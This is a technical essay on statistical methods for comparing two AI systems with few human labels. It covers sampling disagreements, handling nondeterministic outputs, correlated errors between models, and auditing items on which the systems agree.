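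The surrogate's predictions could also fill in the missing results, but this is risky in a comparison. The estimated gap would be the average, over the pool, of the surrogate's probability for A's answer minus its probability for B's. If A itself is the surrogate, and on the 15% of items where the systems disagree it gives its own answers an average probability of 80% and B's 10%, A would lead by 0.7 × 0.15, or 10.5 points, before anyone had labeled any items. Any surrogate that tends to make the same errors as one of the systems creates a less obvious version of this problem. With LURE, the surrogate affects only which items the evaluator checks, so a surrogate that favors one system can make the estimate less precise but can't bias it.

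If some disagreements are more likely to be selected than others, McNemar's test no longer applies to the raw counts. The evaluator can instead use the large-sample confidence interval for LURE, which covers the gap between the two systems on this pool but not on new questions.

### Testing each system separately

An evaluator who already has active testing software might run it on A, then on B, and subtract the results. This wastes labels on errors both systems make, because each run selects cases to find only one system's errors.

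In the example, suppose both systems are right on 1,600 of the agreed items and wrong on 100. Suppose also that, for each system, the surrogate's estimated error probability is the same for every item in a group and matches the group's actual error rate, where the two groups are the agreed items and the disagreements. On an agreed item, each system has about a 6% chance of being wrong. On a disagreement, the chance is 50% for A and 70% for B. If the probability of choosing an item to label is proportional to the square root of this chance, nearly two-thirds of the labels go to agreed items, because there are so many of them.

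| How the evaluator spends 100 labels | Labels on disagreements | Standard error for this pool |
|---|---|---|
| Active testing on A and on B, 50 labels each | About 36 | About 5.8 points |
| The same mix of items, but with both systems graded on every item | About 36 | About 2.2 points |
| Random disagreements | 100 | 1.1 points |
| Disagreements, with a perfect surrogate | 100 | 0.9 points |

The first two figures are slightly too high because they're calculated as if the draws were independent. Grading both systems on the same items helps a lot because their shared errors cancel. Sawade and colleagues used this kind of mixture as a baseline in their 2012 experiments, but the mixture still uses most of its labels on items that can't affect the gap.

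If the evaluator knew the losses perfectly, the ranking would reverse. Each separate run would be exact, and so would the difference between them, while sampling by *z* would still leave 0.9 points of error. This case has no practical use, but it shows that sampling disagreements works better because of what the evaluator actually knows. Comparing the outputs identifies with certainty items that can't affect the gap, whereas a surrogate can only guess where each system is wrong.

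Separate runs make more sense when the evaluator also needs each system's own accuracy, which labels on the disagreements can't provide.

### When the differences vary in size

Active testing is more promising for graded scores, especially when the evaluator can't tell from the answers alone which items matter most. With log loss, for example, suppose A and B both answer yes to a question, A with a probability of 99% and B with 90%. If yes is right, their losses differ by only 0.10. If no is right, they differ by 2.30, because A was more confident in the wrong answer. On another question, A gives yes a probability of 60% and B gives it 40%. They disagree, but their losses differ by 0.41 whichever answer is right.

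How often to check the first question depends on the surrogate. If the surrogate gives "no" a 2% chance, the square root of the expected squared difference is 0.34, so the first question should have more than four-fifths of the second question's chance of selection. If it rules out "no" completely, the square root falls to 0.10, and the first question should have about a quarter of the second's chance. A surrogate that reliably identifies shared overconfidence could therefore greatly reduce the number of labels needed, while an overconfident surrogate would lead to rare, very large weights.

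Hara, Matsuura and colleagues (2024) developed an adaptive method of this kind in *Active Model Selection*. It chooses which cases to label so that the estimated difference between models' test losses has low variance. They report that it finds the best model efficiently on real data.

With log loss, the evaluator can't skip items where the systems give the same answer. If A is often overconfident on questions that both systems get wrong in the same way, B may have the lower average loss even though A does better on most of the items where they disagree. Every item where the two systems' probabilities differ needs some chance of being selected, and the probabilities from two language models usually differ on almost the whole pool.

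## What counts as a disagreement when outputs are long, open-ended or random?

In this method, two outputs count as the same if the scoring rule must give them the same score. In the example, each question has one right answer, so a program can check this by comparing A's answer with B's. The check gets harder as outputs get longer and more open-ended.

### From single letters to agent runs

Disagreements are easiest to detect on multiple-choice questions. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) calls the check trivial because each answer is one letter. A program only has to find the letter in each output, so "I'd go with C" and "C is correct" count as the same answer.

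Short answers need normalisation, which means rules for deciding when answers written differently count as the same. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) treats 64 and 64.00 as one answer but ½ and 0.5 as two, and acknowledges that such a strict rule may mislabel equivalent forms. The grading instructions in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) are looser and accept ½ for 0.5. The strict rule is safer for finding disagreements, because if it separates two forms of the same answer, the evaluator only labels an extra item that contributes zero, whereas if a loose rule merges two different answers, the item is never checked.

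Tolerances cause the same trouble. A grading prompt in *CompassVerifier* (2025) allows numerical answers to be off by 1%. Suppose the right value is 100, A answers 100.8 and B answers 101.3. The answers are within 1% of each other, but only A's is within 1% of 100, so a margin that is fine for grading is too generous for deciding whether two answers agree.

It makes more sense to compare two programs by their behaviour than by their code, because they can share hardly a line and still do the same thing. The evaluator runs both on the same inputs and looks for an input on which their results differ. This is useful when nobody has written down the correct results, because an expert then only has to say which result is right on that input. If a test suite already defines success, the evaluator can use it to grade both programs and needs no labels. Programs that match on every input tried may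 still differ on the next one. Matching behaviour also isn't enough if people grade the code as well. In the coding tasks in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2024), graders also considered whether a program kept to a line limit or used the library the user had asked for.

For long solutions to a maths problem, the evaluator can compare only the final answers, provided the graders ignore the working too. This doesn't work for essays, which have no final answer, or for proofs. Every attempt to prove a theorem ends with the same statement, so comparing endings would treat a flawed proof and a sound one as the same.

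Agents carry out a task in many steps with software tools, and their long logs almost never match. If the score depends only on the end state, such as the files changed or the records entered, the evaluator can compare that instead.

### Why literal matching fails

If two systems' outputs must match word for word, nearly every case counts as a disagreement, because even a single model often fails to reproduce its own text. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five language models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, to zero. On 100 college maths questions, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 50% of the questions, but it didn't produce the same text in all ten runs for any of them. On a task about humorous edits of film and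 band names, the figures were 95% and 0%. Longer outputs agreed less often.

Even outputs of one or two words can fail to match. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models read 1,260 public comments on a US food-assistance rule and name each comment's main argument. The overlap between two models' sets of labels averaged 0.03, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. Yet the models were 93% to 96% accurate at identifying whether a comment supported the rule. Najera and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap may come from models using different words for the same argument. Making the models choose from 17 expert categories removed the deepest disagreements, but the researchers argue that this suppressed real differences in interpretation without resolving them.

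With literal matching, the disagreement rate *d* approaches 1. The comparison stays unbiased, but checking 300 random disagreements then amounts to checking 300 random items, which gives a standard error of 1.8 points for this pool.

### Asking a model whether two outputs are equivalent

A language model can do the matching instead. *CorpusQA* (2026) prompts a model to judge whether two answers have the same value or meaning, and instructs it not to solve the problem. Matching is easier than deciding which output is better. In *CorpusQA* one of the two answers is the reference answer, but here both come from the systems being compared, and both may be wrong.

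Using a model to check whether answers are equivalent can remove nearly all differences in wording. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes running 500 pairs of questions and texts 50 times each. The answers differed as strings about 1% to 7% of the time, but a model checking for equivalence found them the same more than 99% of the time. This figure doesn't measure the checker's accuracy, because a checker that called all answers the same would score 100%.

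A wrong "different" costs one label. A wrong "same" sets an item's contribution to zero when it might be +1 or −1. If the evaluator labels every pair that the checker calls different, then

bias of the estimated gap = sum over items wrongly called the same of (B's score − A's score) / number of items

Suppose that 34 of the 1,700 items counted as agreements are really disagreements, with B alone right on 24 and A alone right on 10. Missing them overstates A's lead by (24 − 10)/2,000, or 0.7 points, so the true gap is 2.3 points, not 3. The evidence for A's lead is also weaker, because McNemar's statistic falls from 15 to 7.7 and the p-value rises from about 0.0001 to 0.005.

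The imbalance between the systems matters more than the number of mistakes. The 34 mistakes would have caused no bias if they had split evenly between the systems, but a bias of 1.7 points if B had been right on all of them. In the worst case, 60 mistakes, only 3.5% of the agreed items, would hide the fact that A and B perform equally well.

If the checker is related to one of the systems being compared, I expect its mistakes to affect the two systems unequally. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) uses the model under evaluation as its own equivalence checker, and lists this as a known limitation. Suppose system A often leaves out a necessary condition, and a checker built on the same model fails to detect the omission. The checker will then treat A's incomplete answers as equivalent to B's complete ones, and each of these mistakes will hide a case where B did better.

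An evaluator can have a person review a random sample of the pairs that the checker marked as the same, label any that really differ, and weight the results to correct the estimate. This removes the bias on average but is imprecise. A sample of 200 would contain about four of the 34 mistakes, and the correction would have a standard error of 0.8 points, which is larger than the bias. Such a sample can reveal a very bad checker, but it is too imprecise to correct the small bias from a fairly good one. It is usually better to have the checker mark every doubtful pair as different. If that sends 100 equivalent pairs to the graders, they have 100 extra pairs to label, but the estimate stays unbiased as long as the same rule scores both outputs.

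### When a system disagrees with itself

If an evaluator runs A twice on the same pool, some of the answers will change. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't prevent this. Atil and colleagues suspect the cause is how providers process many users' requests together. When they ran a small model on their own machines without such optimisations, its outputs were repeatable.

Agents vary more, because a small early difference can change every later step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems graded by tests. Each of 12 combinations of model, agent software and temperature was run ten times. The best and worst runs of each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text. One agent solved 52.9% of the problems at least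 once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, so its result varied between attempts on about 37% of them. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that three runs of one agent on the same office software task had very different scores, including a zero.

The exact 3-point lead therefore applies only to one set of saved outputs. The evaluator may care more about the average gap over many reruns. One run of each system gives an unbiased estimate of that gap, even though items where the systems agree count as zero. Suppose A is right 90% of the time on a question and B 80% of the time. In a single run of both, A alone is right with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and B alone with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The question's expected contribution is 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10, which equals the average gap.

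If the evaluator reruns only the disagreements and uses the new answers, the estimate will be too low. In this case the two scores differ in 26% of first runs. Rerunning those cases would contribute 0.10 each on average, and the other 74% would stay at zero, so the estimate would average 0.026 instead of 0.10. To use reruns, the evaluator has to rerun the whole pool.

### How repeated runs reduce the noise

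Wang splits the variance of a comparison into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from the choice of run. If *N* is the number of questions and each system runs *K* times on each, then

variance of the estimated gap = (data variance + prediction variance / *K*) / *N*

Repeated runs reduce only the variance that comes from the runs. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, Wang found that the standard error from the questions is typically less than half the standard error from the runs. If it is exactly half, the questions account for a fifth of the variance. The following standard errors apply that split to the example's variance of 0.1191 and assume that the evaluator collects every label the comparison needs.

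| Runs per system | Average gap on these questions | Average gap on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 points | 0.8 points |
| 4 | 0.3 points | 0.5 points |
| 16 | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |

The 0.8 points in the first row are unchanged because a single run on each question already includes both kinds of noise. McNemar's test therefore needs no correction for randomness between runs. With several runs, contributions become fractions, and the evaluator should use the standard error instead of McNemar's test.

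On the HumanEval coding problems, Wang estimates that averaging lowers the smallest significant gap from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. Lowering the temperature is not a substitute for averaging. On CRUXEval, another coding benchmark, it reduced the prediction noise but increased the data noise, so the total stayed about the same.

Extra runs also create more disagreements. If A answers 12 three times and 15 once, while B answers 12 all four times, the evaluator needs a label, even though the item can change the difference between their total scores by at most a quarter of a point. If both systems answer 12 three times and 15 once, the item adds nothing to that difference, whatever the right answer is. One label is enough to grade all eight outputs when a question has one right answer, but each new essay may need its own label, so adding questions may be a better use of the labeling budget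 than adding runs.

Averaging also changes what counts as better. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions, each of which A answers correctly 60% of the time and B 61%. With enough runs, the difference becomes statistically significant. But a user who asks either system each question many times and takes the majority answer will get every question right. A user who asks only once will hardly notice the difference. The average over runs is the right measure for someone who will use a system once per task, over many tasks.

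### Choosing the outputs that differ most

If nearly all the outputs differ, an evaluator can label the pairs that differ most. DiffUse, from Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, does this indirectly by clustering the output differences. Selecting the pairs with the largest differences worked less well in their tests, probably because those pairs were too similar to one another or too unusual. Clustering the questions instead didn't consistently beat random selection, so the benefit comes from comparing outputs.

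Feng and colleagues used a more direct rule, adapted from work on image models. For each pair of language models, they chose from 30,000 instructions the ten whose two responses differed most in meaning, with a penalty for resembling instructions already chosen. Without the penalty, four of the ten writing tasks were about poetry. Eight models made 28 pairs, so 280 comparisons were enough for each subject. Thirteen postgraduate volunteers picked the better response or declared a tie, and the researchers used these judgments to rank the models with Elo, the chess rating system.

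The researchers compared the method's ranking of seven models on maths with the models' accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. The method put the top five in the right order and swapped only the last two, which were about 2 points apart. Random selection put the second-best model fifth. These results are encouraging, but most of the models were far apart, with accuracies from 11% to 93%, so the test is weak evidence that the method can rank two systems 3 points apart.

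The selected tasks also affect what the ranking measures. The writing tasks were mostly open-ended, and the volunteers preferred long, detailed responses. GPT-4-Turbo's responses averaged 455 words, while those from ChatGLM3-6B, which came last, averaged 221. A pool with more short factual requests might favour a different model. Feng and colleagues don't reweight the results to represent the full pool, so a large Elo lead doesn't imply a large gap in quality on ordinary requests. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) applies the same principle to reward models, which score other models' outputs.

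Zouhar and colleagues tested a similar rule on machine translation, choosing the texts that the systems translated most differently. It needed about 77% as many labels as random selection to rank the systems equally well. They warn that when an automatic quality score guides the selection, human graders may never see a fault that the score can't detect.

These methods all aim to pick the likely winner or recover a ranking, and none gives an unbiased estimate of the gap. Grading a fixed number of randomly chosen pairs does, but it can take many labels. Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons*, simulated graders who compare random pairs until one system is clearly ahead. This took 338 labels on average when graders preferred the better system about 61% of the time, and 4,491 when they preferred it about 53% of the time. The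 target was 99.9% confidence, but the peeking problem makes the real confidence lower. Stopping when the lead looks large also tends to exaggerate that lead.

An evaluator can group pairs of outputs by similarity and sample at random within each group, which keeps the estimate unbiased if each group's result is weighted by its size. Suppose A and B have each written 2,000 essays, which graders mark as pass or fail. An automatic score sorts the pairs into 600 that differ a lot and 1,400 that differ a little. The first group contains 200 of the 240 discordant pairs, in which one essay passes and the other fails. The best split of 300 labels is about 178 for the first group and 122 for the second. The standard error for this pool is then 1.5 points, compared with 1.8 for 300 labels chosen at random from the whole pool. Matching that precision with random labels would take about 425, so grouping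 saves roughly 30% of the labels, far less than exact matching saves on short answers. If the similarity score were useless, the standard error would rise to 2.2 points, but the estimate would still be unbiased.

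## What do shared errors hide, and how can they be found?

An evaluator who labels only disagreements will miss cases where both systems make the same mistake. These shared errors lower both systems' accuracy but don't change the gap between them. Measuring how accurate either system is therefore requires looking for errors among the items where they agree.

### Visible and shared errors

Every error that A makes is either on a disagreement or on an item where B gives the same wrong answer, so

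A's error rate = (A's errors on disagreements + shared errors) / number of items

The formula for B contains the same number of shared errors, so they cancel when one system's errors are subtracted from the other's. In the example, A is wrong on 150 of the disagreements (7.5% of the pool) and B is wrong on 210 (10.5%).

Suppose that 136 of the 1,700 agreed answers (8%) are wrong and the evaluator doesn't know it. These shared errors make up nearly half of A's 286 errors and about two-fifths of B's 346.

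The outputs alone do set a minimum for the two systems' average error rate. At least one system is wrong on every disagreement, so the average must be at least half the disagreement rate, or 7.5%. Here the true average is 15.8%, more than twice that. *Probability Contracts* (2026) applies a similar bound to pairs of probabilities that language models gave for the same event when asked in two ways. The differences within pairs accounted for only 11% to 52% of the average error. In one configuration the two answers were three times as far apart as in another, yet the average error was more than a third smaller.

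Two systems can also share an error by chance. If A and B failed independently, they would both be wrong on about 50 of the 2,000 questions. If each question had three equally likely wrong options, they would pick the same one on about 16 of those. In the example, they are both wrong on 196 questions and give the same wrong answer on 136, so their errors are strongly correlated. Correlation lowers the variance of a paired test, which makes the gap between the systems easier to measure, but it also means that checking only disagreements misses more of each system's errors.

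### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, for every pair of models on two public leaderboards. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking wrong options at random would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

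Some of the overlap in errors occurs because the models are related. Two Llama models from Meta, for example, agreed on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99.8%, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for a shared developer. This is a problem for evaluators because they mostly compare systems that are already good.

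Such a rate can't reliably be used to estimate the number of shared errors, because the estimate is far too sensitive to the rate, which the evaluator would have to borrow from other models and other questions. The labeled disagreements include 60 items on which A and B are wrong in different ways. If A and B match on 60% of their joint failures, those 60 items are the other 40%, and there are 90 shared errors. At 42% there would be about 44, and at 97% there would be 1,940, which is more than the number of agreed items.

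The comparison with random guessing needs care, because some wrong options are more likely to be chosen than others. If one is a common mistake, two unrelated models may both choose it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore estimated a baseline for each pair from how often the 36 other models gave the same wrong answers as each other on each question. Their measure is the share of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer, out of those in which at least one is wrong. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, four pairs chosen to span the range scored between 2% and 47%. A and B would score 136 out of 436, or 31%.

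Across ten benchmarks, the models still shared more mistakes than this stricter baseline predicts. The excess was about twice as large for the pairs whose open-ended writing was most similar in structure as for the pairs whose writing was least similar. The baseline makes no difference for measuring A's accuracy, since an error on a trick question counts like any other, but it matters when choosing a second model to catch the first one's mistakes.

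Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure of similarity called CAPA that corrects for accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models give the same answer when each picks at random according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the figure for two independent models that are equally accurate. If *a* and *b* are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and every question has *k* options, then

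expected agreement = *a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*) / (*k* − 1)

A CAPA of 0 means the models are no more alike than independent ones, and 1 means they are identical. If the models' probabilities are unavailable, the evaluator can compute CAPA from their answers alone. A and B agree on 85% of the pool. With four options per question and the 136 shared errors, expected agreement is 71.7% and CAPA is 0.47. An evaluator who assumed that all the agreed answers were right would overestimate both systems' accuracy, expect 83.1% agreement, and get a CAPA of only 0.12, which makes the systems look less alike than they are.

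Goel and colleagues found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. The models that they and Kim and colleagues tested are now old, but newer ones behave similarly. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.38 on MMLU-Pro among 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a larger test, all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, though not necessarily with the same answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an error correlation among AI judges of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers, but only 0.07 between frontier and open-weight models.

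These figures could have several causes, one of which is that some questions are hard for everyone. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) describes a language-understanding test in which all 32 models differed from the human answer on 38 items. If the models' errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The paper notes that differences in difficulty could explain the gap without any shared flaw in the models.

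Faulty answer keys are another possible cause of apparent shared errors, because they can mark several systems wrong for the same correct answer. They seem to explain only a small part of the overlap. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of different small models on estimation problems correlated at 0.59, and removing the 5.5% of items with suspect answers changed the average error per item by only about 5%. Faulty keys seem to explain more when nearly every model in a large group gives the same "wrong" answer. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of 37 models did so, and six of those questions were flawed.

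### What agreement is worth as evidence

Agreement still gives some information about whether an answer is correct. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer questions and measured how improbable the words of each answer were according to a second model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, a randomly chosen wrong answer scored as more improbable than a randomly chosen right one 73% of the time. Using the first model's own uncertainty instead gave 59%, and guessing would give 50%. The largest models had 8 billion parameters, so the figures are weak evidence about frontier systems, but an effect in the same direction is plausible.

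The two findings are compatible. In the example, A is wrong on 50% of the disagreements and 8% of the agreed items, so it is much more likely to be wrong when the systems disagree. But there are so many more agreed items that they still contain nearly half of A's errors.

Agreement between models is much more reliable in some subjects than in others. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) gave the same questions to four models from different developers. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, but only 77% on GPQA Diamond and 70% on MMLU-Pro. The GPQA figure is rough because it is based on only about 26 unanimous answers, 6 of them wrong. Liu found that the shared errors came from models applying the same convention or rule of thumb, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question called for another. In maths, models that get a question wrong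 tend to give different wrong answers.

Medical questions fall in between. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that even when all eight candidate answers agreed, 13% to 22% of answers were wrong on three medical benchmarks. For tasks that call for judgement, people may disagree with the models' whole approach. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in 100 excerpts from maths tutoring. The models' chance-corrected agreement with each other was 0.76 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with the human consensus was only 0.52 to 0.60.

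An evaluator can't look up the right figure for a new pool. The 8% in the example could easily have been 0.5% or 25%.

### A surrogate that makes the same mistakes

Shared errors do more damage when an evaluator uses active testing to measure a single system. A surrogate model predicts where that system is likely to be wrong. If the surrogate confidently makes the same mistake as the system, it predicts a low loss, and the item is unlikely to be selected.

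Suppose a pool of 1,000 items contains 20 errors of this kind, and the system is right on everything else. Uniform sampling would pick each item with probability 1/1,000 per draw. Suppose the surrogate lowers this fiftyfold, to 1/50,000, for each of the 20 errors. A single draw then finds an error with probability 20/50,000, or 0.0004. The chance that 50 independent draws miss all 20 is 0.9996⁵⁰, or about 98%, in which case the evaluator reports an error rate of zero.

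In nearly all the other runs, the evaluator finds exactly one error. Its importance weight is 1/(1,000 × 1/50,000), or 50. Averaged over 50 draws, this adds 1 to the estimate, so the evaluator reports an error rate of 100%. The method is still unbiased, because a 2% chance of reporting 100% averages out to the true rate of 2%, although no single run comes close to that rate.

| How the evaluator draws 50 items | Chance of missing all 20 errors | What one hit adds | Standard error |
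|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 36% | 2 points | 2.0 points |
| As the surrogate suggests | 98% | 100 points | 14.1 points |
| Half uniformly, half as the surrogate suggests | 60% | 3.9 points | 2.8 points |

An evaluator whose run misses every error would get no warning, because all the observed losses are zero and so the calculated standard error is zero too. Drawing more items barely helps, since it would take about 7,500 independent draws to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

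Confident errors are common enough to make this a risk. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed results from 53 people who had each asked models the same questions 50 times. When GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on GPQA Diamond, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases. On 28% of the questions, it was confidently wrong for every person, so different prompts didn't expose the error. Ding also found that two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers as GPT more often than expected by chance.

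A more accurate surrogate isn't necessarily safer, because accurate models make more similar errors. Giving every item a minimum chance of selection, as Kossen and colleagues did, is more dependable. In the last row of the table, a generous minimum prevents absurd results, but in this extreme case it is still worse than ignoring the surrogate.

The comparison of A and B doesn't have this weakness if the evaluator samples the disagreements uniformly. Mistakes that the surrogate shares with both systems don't affect the gap between them. If the surrogate shares a mistake with only one system, A and B disagree on that case, so the case is as likely to be sampled as any other disagreement.

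### Auditing the agreed items

To measure shared errors, the evaluator has to label a random sample of the agreed items, called an audit sample. One label grades both systems, since their answers are the same. Suppose the evaluator has labeled all 300 disagreements, then labels an audit sample of 100 agreed items and finds 8 errors.

The results come from two groups that the evaluator sampled at different rates, so each group has to count in proportion to its size:

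error rate = sum over the groups of (group's share of the pool × share of its labeled items that are wrong)

A's overall error rate is 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 8%, or 14.3%. B's is 0.15 × 70% + 0.85 × 8%, or 17.3%. Their accuracies are therefore about 85.7% and 82.7%. Assuming that the systems are always correct when they agree would have given 92.5% and 89.5%.

This is the stratified estimator. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, set it out for measuring one model, together with its variance. If *W* is a group's share of the pool, *G* its size, *n* the number of labels it gets and *e* the share of those that are wrong, then the estimated variance is

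variance = sum over the groups of *W*² × (1 − *n*/*G*) × *e* × (1 − *e*) / (*n* − 1)

The disagreements add nothing to the variance, because the evaluator has labeled all of them and 1 − *n*/*G* is zero. The agreed items contribute 0.85² × (1 − 100/1,700) × 0.08 × 0.92 / 99, which gives a standard error of 2.2 points. With only eight errors, an exact binomial interval is better. It puts the share of agreed answers that are wrong between 3.5% and 15.2%, so A's accuracy on this pool is between about 80% and 89.5%.

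B's accuracy is just as uncertain, and its interval, from about 77% to 86.5%, overlaps most of A's. The overlap doesn't weaken the case for A, because if the audit sample happened to contain too many errors, both estimates are too low by the same amount and the gap on this pool is still exactly 3 points.

Reviewers checking cases where the systems agreed shouldn't be told about the agreement, since they might accept the answer without checking it carefully. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) used this approach to audit a cybersecurity benchmark. Experts had already adjudicated 107 disagreements between earlier checks. Reviewers then examined 90 of the 1,400 tasks without disagreements. They saw the task materials but not the recorded labels or the reports from two earlier rounds of checking by language models. They found two errors.

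If a language model did the matching, the same reviewers can check its matches at little extra cost.

### When the audit finds no errors

Some agreed answers may be wrong even if an audit finds no errors. If a share *r* of them is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen answers include no errors is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below 3/*n*, a bound known as the rule of three.

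If the evaluator labels 100 of the agreed answers and finds no errors, up to 3% of the agreed answers (51 items) could still be wrong. A's accuracy would then lie between about 90% and 92.5%. To show that shared errors lower each system's accuracy by less than 1 point, the evaluator would need to label about 255 agreed answers and find no errors.

The CyberGym reviewers found no errors in 40 tasks that earlier checks had passed as consistent. By the rule of three, as many as 7.5% of such tasks might still be faulty, and the paper rightly warns that groups without observed errors may contain some. Similarly, Chen found that each of 130 GPQA Diamond questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models, and reported an upper limit of 3% for questions that all the models would miss. The rule of three gives 2.3%, but Chen used a two-sided interval, for which the bound is about 3.7/*n*.

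The ordinary variance formula fails here. If *e* is zero, it gives a standard error of zero, so finding no errors in five audited items would be as strong evidence as finding none in 500.

### Dividing the labels between gap and accuracy

If the budget is fixed at 300 labels, every label on an agreed item leaves a disagreement unchecked. For the gap alone, the best choice is to spend everything on the disagreements. For A's accuracy, the variance is smallest when each group gets labels in proportion to

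group's share of the pool × √(error rate × (1 − error rate))

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. It assigns labels in proportion to each group's share of the items multiplied by the standard deviation of its results, so larger and less predictable groups get more. The product is 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 for the disagreements and 0.85 × 0.27 = 0.23 for the agreed items, so about a quarter of the labels should go to disagreements. The calculation for B gives nearly the same split.

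| Labels on disagreements | Labels on agreed items | Standard error of the gap | Standard error of A's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0 | No estimate |
| 270 | 30 | 0.3 points | 4.2 points |
| 200 | 100 | 0.5 points | 2.3 points |
| 150 | 150 | 0.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 74 | 226 | 1.3 points | 1.6 points |
| 300 random items from the whole pool | – | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |

These figures are for this pool. An even split estimates A's accuracy slightly better than a random sample does, and the gap more than twice as well, so there is little reason to sample the whole pool at random once the disagreements are known.

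For most purposes, an audit of about 100 items seems a good compromise. With the audit, the accuracy gap between A and B is no longer exact for the test questions, but it was already only an estimate for new ones. The standard error for new questions rises only from 0.8 to 0.9 points, and the evaluator learns that A's accuracy is closer to 86% than 93%. An evaluator who only has to choose between A and B can skip the audit if the two cost the same.

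Neyman allocation requires the evaluator to guess the error rates that the labels are meant to reveal. A moderately wrong guess does little harm. If the evaluator expected 1% of the agreed answers to be wrong instead of 8%, the standard error of A's accuracy would rise from 1.6 to 1.8 points. Near-certainty that the agreed answers are right does more harm, because an evaluator who expected one error in 10,000 agreed items would choose roughly the 270–30 split, with a standard error of 4.2 points.

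The same problem occurs with automatic scores. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) uses them to predict where human labels will vary, and shows that allocating labels by these predictions backfires when a group that is still very uncertain gets too few. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) recommends giving each group labels in proportion to its size, and using Neyman allocation only if the predictions are well calibrated.

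Choi and colleagues compared ways of dividing 200 labels among groups of answers to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy on MMLU-Pro. They grouped the answers by the confidence that the model reported. Dividing the labels in proportion to group size gave a typical error of 2.46 points, and the ideal Neyman allocation gave 2.41. Giving every group the same number of labels gave 4.56, because most answers fell into a few large groups. A plain random sample of 200 would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so grouping by confidence helped a little with the first two allocations but made the estimate worse with equal numbers. Choi and colleagues also warn against checking mostly low-confidence answers, because this leaves confident errors underrepresented.

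### Looking where shared errors are likely

It often makes sense to group the agreed items by the answer the systems gave, because one kind of answer may be far less reliable than another. In *Label-Free Role-Aware Segmentation of Classroom Recordings* (2026), software and an existing transcript each marked who was speaking, and people listened to random clips from the parts where the two agreed. The transcript was wrong 3.5% of the time when both had marked the teacher, but 56.5% of the time when both had marked a student, apparently because "student" was used for whatever was left over. Pooling the two groups would have produced a moderate error rate and hidden the cause.

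If an evaluator samples some groups more heavily than others, the results need to be weighted by each group's actual share. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) checked automatically generated labels for Amazon product data against the majority vote of 21 AI judges. The labels matched the vote on 11,310 of 12,726 items. An expert re-examined 400 of the matching items, 300 on which the judges had been split and 100 on which they had been unanimous, and overturned 12, or 3.0%. All 12 were among the 300 split items, which gives that group an error rate of 4%. Split items made up three-quarters of the sample but only about 59% of all matching items, so the weighted error rate is 0.59 × 4%, or about 2.4%.

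Scarinci and colleagues estimate that 97.9% of their final labels are right, with an interval from 96.7% to 99.0%. Uncertainty about the split votes alone would produce almost exactly this interval, as if the unanimous items were certain to be correct. By the rule of three, up to 3% of the unanimous items could be wrong, which would lower the figure by about another point.

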